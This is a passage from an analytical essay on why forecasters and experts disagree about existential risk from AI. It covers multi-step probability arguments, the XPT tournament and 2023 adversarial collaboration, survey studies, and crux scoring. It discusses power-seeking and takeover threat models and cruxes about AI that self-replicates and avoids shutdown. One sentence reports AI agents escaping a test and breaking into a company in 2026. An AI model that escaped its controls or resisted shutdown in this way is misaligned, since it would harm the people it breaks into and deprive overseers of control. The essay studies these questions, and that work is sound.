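By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but didn't publish new figures for the six steps. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. That estimate has no deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking, so it may not mean that his original estimate rose further. He does say he became more pessimistic after trying to write a detailed plan for building superintelligence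 safely. The plan depended on either luck or weaker AI systems, which might be untrustworthy, solving the problem quickly.

AI progress alone could raise an estimate from 5% to 10%. The first two steps in Carlsmith's argument look much more likely now than they did in 2021, and treating both as certain while keeping his other answers gives 9.9%. Doing the same for Thorstad and Kokotajlo gives 0.00015% and 63%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than 400,000, because they disagree mainly about what happens after companies build such systems.

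### Which outcome needs the long chain?

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps turns modest differences into large ones. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90% probability gets a total of 53%, while someone who gives each step 40% gets 0.4%. Their estimates for each step differ by a factor of 2.25, but their totals differ by a factor of 130.

The number of steps is also a choice. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* divides a similar argument into five claims, and Carlsmith's appendix has a version with three. If each step has a probability of 80%, three steps give a total of 51%, five give 33% and six give 26%. People may hesitate to give any claim a probability as high as 98%, so each extra step lowers the total, even though splitting a claim in two should raise the probability of each part and leave the total unchanged. They may also forget that accepting one step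 should change their estimate of the next. For example, if companies have already released dangerous systems despite several warnings, they are probably less competent than they seemed, which makes the later steps more likely.

Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. It may be why Kokotajlo, who raised this concern, gave an overall estimate of 65% when his six answers multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was also higher than the product of their medians, though the two need not match. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem but points out that a short argument makes it easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong. His three-step version also gave about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%), but he admits this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

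In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls 5% "much too low" and objects to the direction of the chain as well as its length. He thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, and his own estimate of at least 77% comes from only three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. Lifland (2022) makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe could happen, but Lifland would prefer to ask how humanity could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

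Such a state might require that:

1. developers learn to control the goals of AI systems;
2. every leading company uses the method;
3. people notice failures in time;
4. nobody uses AI to seize power;
5. people keep real influence over institutions that rely on AI;
6. all of this lasts.

If avoiding catastrophe requires six conditions to hold, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 53% and the risk of catastrophe is 47%. If each has a 40% chance instead, the risk is 99.6%.

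Both calculations are valid, but they make different assumptions about what happens when something fails. Suppose each of six safeguards has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. If any one is enough to prevent a catastrophe, the risk is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. If all six have to work, the risk is 47%. Two people could therefore agree on how reliable each safeguard is and still differ as much as a confident sceptic and a very worried expert.

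Real safeguards are unlikely to fail independently. A system that can fool its developers might fool outside inspectors too. If all six safeguards always worked or failed together, the risk would be 10% on either assumption. Anyone who reaches one in a million by multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities therefore needs a good reason to think a single system couldn't defeat several of them at once. Likewise, anyone who multiplies the probabilities of meeting six requirements for survival has to explain why meeting one wouldn't make meeting the others much more likely.

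Forecasters can test their own framing by estimating both chains separately, because the probabilities of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%. Someone who got 5% from Carlsmith's steps and 53% from the list above would have 42% unaccounted for. Some of that would be catastrophes that Carlsmith left out, such as misuse. The rest would be cases where people survived even though one of the six requirements wasn't met, for example if developers failed to control a system's goals but the system was too weak to do much harm. The forecaster would still need a threat model to divide the 42% between the two.

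Carlsmith rewrote his argument in positive terms and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. However, any one of six good outcomes was still enough for survival in that version, so it tested the effect of positive wording but not Soares's objection. The choice of model also depends on the deadline. Carlsmith's chain suits a question about a particular kind of disaster by 2070, but a list of requirements for survival is better for asking whether humanity will stay safe indefinitely, since safeguards that work for 50 years may still fail later.

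### How 2.76% became 17.42%

The way a person combines a fixed set of considerations can change their estimate more than new evidence does. In June 2025 Robins worked through a list of 11 possible reasons not to expect doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that intelligence brings moral goodness. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, had compiled the list. Robins's answers gave a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040.

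He thought this was too high and multiplied it by three factors. The first was 0.75, because past predictions of doom had failed. The second was 0.2, because superforecasters gave low estimates, and the third was 0.6, because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried:

$$30.63\% \times 0.75 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 \approx 2.76\%$$

Within two weeks he had revised the article, and the result became 3.38%, from a starting figure of about 37.5%. Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* records a debate in which Robins's estimate rose from about 3% to 8%.

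In August 2026 Robins published a new calculation. His starting figure had risen only to 42.22%, but he had dropped the first and third factors and changed how he used the second. He now took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 40% on his own figure:

$$0.6 \times 0.88\% + 0.4 \times 42.22\% \approx 17.42\%$$

Robins attributes most of the increase to the new method, and applying each method to both starting figures confirms this:

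| Method | Starting from 37.5% (2025) | Starting from 42.22% (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the probability by the three factors | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Multiply the odds by the three factors | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Average the logarithms of the odds, with 60% weight on superforecasters | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Average the probabilities, with 60% weight on superforecasters | 15.5% | 17.4% |

A year of new evidence about the 11 claims added 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the method, while switching from his first method to his second added at least 12 points.

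The first method was a mistake because Robins multiplied the probability by what he called Bayes factors, another name for likelihood ratios, which should multiply the odds. The three factors multiply to 0.09, so, as a reader pointed out, his method could never give an answer above 9%, even if he started out certain of doom. The second method is defensible, but so is averaging the log odds, which gives less than a third of his answer. Robins admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged differently. Also, the superforecasters' figure is for a catastrophe, which isn't the outcome he was estimating.

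### What divides the experts?

Two studies have looked for the beliefs that separate worried experts from the rest. For one of them, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in AI, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with various technical terms. Respondents who thought future AI systems would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposing view is that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

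These are clusters of beliefs, and many respondents probably don't fit neatly into either. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both.

Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried. The abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which is too low. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

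The survey supports that only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief, and people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn about the concept. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded. Field also had participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and none clearly changed their opinions.

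*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examines what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. The latest version, from September 2026, covers episodes from 2018 to March 2026. AI systems broke each guest's arguments into premises and compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradicting each other. The study then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers resolved their other differences.

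On average, 40% of the root disagreements in a pair were about causes and effects, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about values. Speakers disagreed about facts much less than expected from their share of the premises, which was 39%. Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute to optimists tending to see AI as something that engineers design, without the drives that evolution gave animals, while pessimists tended to see it as a process whose abilities and faults emerge in ways that nobody can fully foresee. The two sides' arguments were similar in length, with an average of 5.85 premises behind pessimistic conclusions and 5.47 behind optimistic ones across all AI topics.

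The study covers the guests of one podcast, who may not have given their real reasons in an interview. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the AI systems had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that doesn't show that the systems correctly identified the sources of the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues also matched the two sides' arguments by hand, so "design versus emergence" is partly their own interpretation. The guests weren't asked for probabilities, so the study can't show how much an estimate would change if a guest gave up one of these beliefs.

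LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually and defences to improve with it. For instance, people's own AI assistants would block manipulative systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He thinks people could recover from a failure and build better defences. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to writing the most complex program ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. He thinks people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure.

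## What happened when superforecasters and experts debated the risk?

LeCun and Yampolskiy usually argue their positions in interviews, with nobody from the other side there to object. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people who disagree about AI risk to debate each other at length, first in the XPT in 2022 and then in a smaller follow-up in 2023.

### Four months of argument

For the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to Hadshar and the institute, participants went through four stages and worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' arguments.

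The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons, hoping that these would make other people's forecasts more accurate. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, so participants also had to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast.

On AI, the teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive in time and how they could kill so many people. Participants who gave low estimates thought progress might require new breakthroughs, or that AI systems might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Those who gave high estimates pointed out that AI might need to succeed only once, and suggested that people could be killed by engineered diseases, attacks on supply chains, or wars between AI systems in which they were caught in the middle.

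The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The AI experts' final median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was still eight times the superforecasters'.

The superforecasters knew how worried the experts were. They predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts did, and predicted other superforecasters' forecasts better than the experts did. This doesn't show that they understood the experts' reasons, but it rules out the simplest explanation for why the two groups didn't converge, that the superforecasters hadn't noticed the disagreement.

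Within both groups, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of experts on this measure, the median for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar and the institute suggest that these people's forecasts may deserve more weight if those who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting distant events. Nobody knows whether they are, and the 0.24% median comes from five people. Superforecasters also belong to a small social group and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, which could explain why they predicted each other so well.

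Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. They suggest that participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views.

### Complaints about the debate

Rosenberg and colleagues quote several readers who thought the XPT had not given persuasion a fair chance. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw comments and messages dwindle as the tournament went on.

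The institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. McCluskey could still be right about what he saw, since only about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen people. If all the teams were that size and the AI experts were spread evenly, each team would have had roughly two.

Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described a tiring process. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the reasoning had faded. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another couldn't remember ever having a comment-thread conversation that changed both people's minds, and kept wanting to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people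 stubborn.

McCluskey admitted that after spending so much time among people who took AI seriously, he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people thought recent progress was hype, and he wasn't prepared to explain why he disagreed.

If these problems were the main obstacle, a debate with fewer people, a single subject and real conversations should have brought the two sides closer together.

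### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. It ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the XPT. All had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and they had stood out for the quality of their reasoning and their willingness to collaborate. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them.

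Before the debate, the organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most sceptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The organisers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some did extra work unpaid. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

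Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. They also started discussions on an online forum and intervened a few times when people became combative.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or a collapse that kept the annual world economy below $1 trillion or the population below one million for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled billions of people would not count unless the economy collapsed.

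| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. That median went from 250 times the sceptics' median to 167 times. The two groups' final estimates nearly overlapped, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%.

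Even this small convergence may have had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and AI risk was suddenly in the news. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species had gone extinct, one had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

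Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typo. The group's median estimate rose slightly, while its mean fell. To find out how much the debate contributed to these changes, the organisers would have needed a similar group who followed the news for eight weeks without debating.

At least 15 of the 22 participants changed their estimates, but the groups still ended up far apart. That share looks high next to other adversarial collaborations, though the measures differ. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. A participant who goes from 21% to 18% counts as having changed their estimate, but a scholar describing their beliefs in words might not mention so small a change.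 Scholars can also often run an experiment on the point in dispute, which nobody could do here.

The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the medians do not show what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe. Each side had only 11 people, and a few different recruits could have changed the figures considerably. Open Philanthropy's involvement probably helped the organisers find good advocates for the concerned side, which makes it more striking that the sceptics barely changed their estimates. However, Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent reading list or question sessions to give the concerned group the best case for scepticism.

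The debate also took place in the spring of 2023, before anyone had seen AI agents escape from a test and break into a company, as OpenAI's did in 2026. The same 22 people might react differently to evidence like that than they did to essays and thought experiments.

### Could each side explain the other's view?

At the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They grouped the answers under headings, so readers can check which of each side's arguments appeared in the other side's summary.

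| Argument | Who made it | In the other side's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Sceptics | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Sceptics | Yes |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | Sceptics | Yes |
| People will probably manage to align and control AI | Sceptics | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI would want to harm people on a large scale | Sceptics | Partly |
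| 2100 is too soon | Sceptics | No |
| Survival requires many things to go right | Concerned | No |
| Base rates are little help with transformative technology | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is progressing very fast | Concerned | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Concerned | Yes |
| Nobody knows how to solve alignment | Concerned | Yes |
| Competition encourages companies to be careless | Concerned | Yes |

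Some participants could imitate their opponents. One sceptic, writing as a member of the concerned group, complained about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their failure to explain why instrumental convergence wasn't a serious danger. The sceptics also credited the concerned group with the argument that even an unlikely outcome calls for great caution if it is terrible enough, though the group itself stressed this much less.

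Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the disagreement. The summaries support this, but they omit two important arguments. The first is about whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires many things to happen. Depending on the answer, the same set of probabilities can produce very different estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making this argument, so it may not have mattered much to the rest of the group. The second is the sceptics' claim that 2100 is too soon, which concerns timing, one of the largest differences between the groups.

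Listing an argument is also easier than understanding why someone finds it convincing. Some participants felt the other group had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. The organisers didn't ask participants whether they felt the other side understood them. A harder test would have been to mix the summaries with the originals and ask participants which ones their own side had written.

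Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that he thought the evidence was good enough to reject poor engagement as the explanation, though he said readers should judge for themselves. He asked whether critics believed that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement, and said there was no evidence that it would. There is no direct evidence against it either, because nobody has tried a discussion that long. But if unfamiliarity with the arguments had been the main obstacle, 80 hours of work should have moved the median sceptic's estimate by more than 0.02 percentage points.

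### Disagreement about the distant future

The organisers also tested whether the two groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. On the questions they tried, differences in the groups' forecasts explained little of the disagreement. The groups differed much more in what they expected after that date.

The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as AI dominating people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other animals in 2023. A sceptic who expects AI to become that powerful in 2450 could think it extremely dangerous and still put the risk by 2100 close to zero.

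The groups' estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years, 40% and 30%, are consistent with this. However, Rosenberg and colleagues counted three outcomes as severe harm: extinction, misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI lowering human wellbeing to less than 4 out of 10 through misalignment, accidents or misuse. A long and miserable future in which nobody died early would therefore count. The two groups may have given similar totals while worrying about different outcomes.

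The XPT provides a cleaner test, because it extended the deadline without broadening the outcome. When the organisers asked about extinction assuming AGI by 2070, they set two deadlines, 2100 and 2200. Hadshar and the institute give the medians:

| Assuming AGI by 2070 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% |

Extending the forecast period by another century tripled the superforecasters' estimate but barely changed the experts', so the gap fell from sixfold to a little over twofold. Superforecasters seem to have expected a long delay between the arrival of AGI and the greatest danger, whereas the experts expected most of the danger within 30 years. The question covered extinction from any cause, but the superforecasters thought that causes other than AI added little risk.

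Besides timing, Rosenberg and colleagues name three long-term disagreements: how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced system, and how well society will respond. They also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, a question that doesn't depend on whether anyone would survive in a remote place. The two sides were still far apart, with a median of 32% among the concerned participants and 1% among the sceptics.

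The sceptics also took the risk seriously. Many thought their own estimates were alarmingly high, and one said that sceptics considered 1% a high risk.

### Starting assumptions and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreements that went beyond AI. The two sides had different starting points (slow change for the sceptics, the fate of other species for the concerned group). The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

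In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for other risks. Karger told 80,000 Hours that a broader difference in outlook, such as how much people expect from regulators, might also explain this.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether the two groups' different attitudes to long arguments reflected different worldviews. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust such arguments only when they were about AI, which could mean it was making an exception for an idea it was attached to. Another thought the difference might just reflect which side had to argue against precedent, so the two sides might swap methods on a question where precedent favoured the concerned group.

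This second explanation seems at least partly right. The sceptics had theories too. For example, they believed that people will solve the alignment problem before it becomes dangerous, which no precedent establishes either. They didn't have to defend these theories in as much detail because the historical record favoured their overall position.

A commenter accepted that precedent probably explained the difference, but didn't think this helped the concerned group, because forecasters get no extra credit for defending the harder position. If a long argument fails to bring intelligent people with good forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion, the commenter took that as an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. The commenter also compared the situation to academic philosophy, which is full of arguments that convince hardly anyone except the people who make them.

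The strength of this evidence depends on whether people who forecast elections and wars well are also better at judging arguments about superintelligence, which no one has shown. The same commenter suspected AI safety researchers of bias because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising an estimate to 2% or 3%. But superforecasters may also have reasons to avoid looking gullible, and neither group's motives show which estimate is closer to the truth.

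Researchers could find out by having the same people debate other subjects, including some where the concerned group could appeal to precedent. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this among its open questions, along with whether people who put more trust in theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts.

Personality may also contribute to the disagreement. The organisers noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which might mean they were more conscientious. Early reviewers of the study suggested that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. These are only impressions, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who are used to working carefully through long lists of questions.

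### An evening at Harvard

Most people in these debates had formed an opinion before they began, and the sceptics in the follow-up had already taken part in the XPT, so they were harder to persuade than newcomers would have been.

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and answered the audience's questions. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, for example that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

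The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up and six went down. How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
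| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it. Before the event, people's familiarity did not correlate significantly with their estimates. Afterwards, people who had known less beforehand tended to give higher estimates.

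People who had heard only a little about the risk moved by more percentage points in about an hour than the concerned group's median did in eight weeks. One likely reason is that most of the arguments were new to them, while better-informed people had already taken those arguments into account. The newcomers also had fewer counterarguments. The experts' average fell because two of the ten lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that experts in general would do the same.

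The event doesn't show that newcomers would move towards the truth. Soares was the only speaker making a case, and the same audience might have left less worried if LeCun had spoken instead. Newcomers also became more confident, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after hearing mainly one side.

The survey has other weaknesses. People may have felt they were supposed to give a higher number after the talk, even though their answers were anonymous. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and those Soares didn't persuade may have been less likely to stay for the second. Respondents answered the question about familiarity only at the end, so people who found the talk eye-opening may have underrated how much they knew beforehand.

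The question also differed from the one in the 2023 debate. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which excludes the political response that led three of the concerned participants to lower their estimates. Respondents also chose from ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%". All the 11 sceptics' estimates in 2023, from one in a billion to 3%, would have fallen in that range, so a survey like this could not have detected any of their changes of mind.

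## What evidence would change each side's mind?

Participants in the 2023 debate barely changed their estimates after eight weeks of argument, so the organisers also asked which future events would change them. They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions that would have answers by 2030, long before anyone knows whether AI has caused a catastrophe by 2100.

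The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions. Every two weeks the organisers turned roughly 11 of the most promising into precise forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They answered 33 questions this way and spent about an hour on each of another four, which were more detailed. For every question they estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers the organisers calculated how likely each person must think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

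### Nobody can expect to be persuaded

They could calculate this because the estimates a person might hold in future have to average out to the one they hold now:

$$P(U) = P(c)\,P(U \mid c) + P(\neg c)\,P(U \mid \neg c)$$

Here U is an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, c means that the crux event happens, and ¬c means that it doesn't. In an example from the study, a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%:

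$$0.20 \times 6.2\% + 0.80 \times 29.7\% = 1.24\% + 23.76\% = 25\%$$

If the average came to 20%, the person would already be expecting to become less worried, and ought to lower their estimate now.

The same rule limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.1% and sees a probability q that they will ever raise their estimate to 1% or more. Those cases alone contribute at least q × 1% to the average of their possible future estimates. That average must equal 0.1%, so q can't be higher than 10%. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to someone who puts the risk at one in a million. That person must think there is at most a one in a thousand chance of ever learning something that raises their estimate to 0.1%.

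One sceptic in the debate encountered this rule while talking to another participant. The sceptic had put the risk at one in 100 million, then guessed there was a 50% chance of changing this forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic realised that the forecast was therefore probably too low and raised it tenfold.

Worried people can consistently expect much larger changes in their estimates than sceptics can. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% can think it 75% likely that their estimate will fall below 1%, as long as they expect to become nearly certain of catastrophe otherwise. A sceptic who says that hardly anything likely to happen by 2030 would change their mind much needn't be stubborn, since this follows from their low estimate. The only question is whether that estimate is justified.

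### Two ways to score a crux

An event that would change someone's estimate a great deal is a poor crux if they think it will almost certainly not happen. The study's first measure, the value of information (VOI), therefore weights each change by its probability:

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U \mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U \mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

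D measures how much higher a forecaster would expect to score by saying p instead of q, if p is right and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Because the score is logarithmic, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%.

With logarithms to base 10, the concerned person's crux has a VOI of about 0.013. To put that number in context, the study compares it with the VOI of learning whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the maximum possible. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, that maximum is about 0.244, so the crux provides about 5% of it. This is typical of the best question the study found for each concerned participant. The sceptics' best questions typically provided nearly 10% of their maximum, but their maximum was far smaller.

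The second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), is about two people. Their disagreement is the sum of D in both directions, which *Scoring alternative forecast distributions* describes as Kullback's symmetric distance. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

$$J(a,b) = D(a\,\|\,b) + D(b\,\|\,a)$$

$$\text{VOD} = J(a,b) - \big[\,w\,J(a_c,b_c) + (1-w)\,J(a_{\neg c},b_{\neg c})\,\big]$$

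The two people's estimates of the risk are a and b, and the subscripts mark their estimates if the event did or didn't happen. The weight w is a compromise between their probabilities for the event, found by multiplying their two odds and taking the square root. A positive VOD means learning whether the event happened should bring their estimates closer together, and a negative one means it should drive them apart.

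### What each side was waiting for

The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions, all about events by 2030. For comparison, the median estimate of the risk at the start of the project was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
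|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
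| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year or more | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

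Each group's best crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that anything able to persuade their peers would probably persuade them too, rather than planning to copy those peers. Participants didn't extend this trust to the other side. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate if the alignment researchers halved theirs. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views shouldn't be convincing if their current arguments weren't.

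The sceptics cared most about evidence on lethal technology and on AI systems that visibly seek power, while the concerned group cared most about evidence on alignment and war. Evidence that changed one side's mind would therefore often have little effect on the other's.

The answers to six questions would not change the median participant's estimate of the risk in either group. These questions included whether US growth would speed up, whether AI would write academic reviews and popular apps without help, and whether a law would require tests before release. More than half the participants saw little connection between 4% growth and the danger from AI, and some pointed out that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Most milestones in AI capability would also have little effect on participants' estimates. The sceptics' median probability that AI would write 10,000 lines of code without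 bugs was 70%, but success would leave their estimate of the risk almost unchanged.

Some of these results may be due to the wording of the questions. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, yet a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of it had no value, partly because participants thought such examples would be easy to produce. With only 11 people on each side, much of the ranking below the top few questions is also due to chance. People may also be bad at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference, yet the political response to AI led three of them to lower their estimates during the project.

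### The crux that both sides accepted

One of the best questions for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It was the best crux in the set for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

The median pair on this measure were a sceptic whom the study calls Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9%:

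| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the finding by the end of 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if an evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability of the finding is 22%, and the answer should reduce their disagreement by 5.35%, from 22.7 points to the study's figure of 21.5. Averaging the last two gaps directly gives 21.7.

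The narrowing comes from the case where no evaluator finds anything. If one does, the gap in percentage points grows, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's estimate hardly changes. Blake is unusual, since the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%. But that sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, so the increase has little effect on the average.

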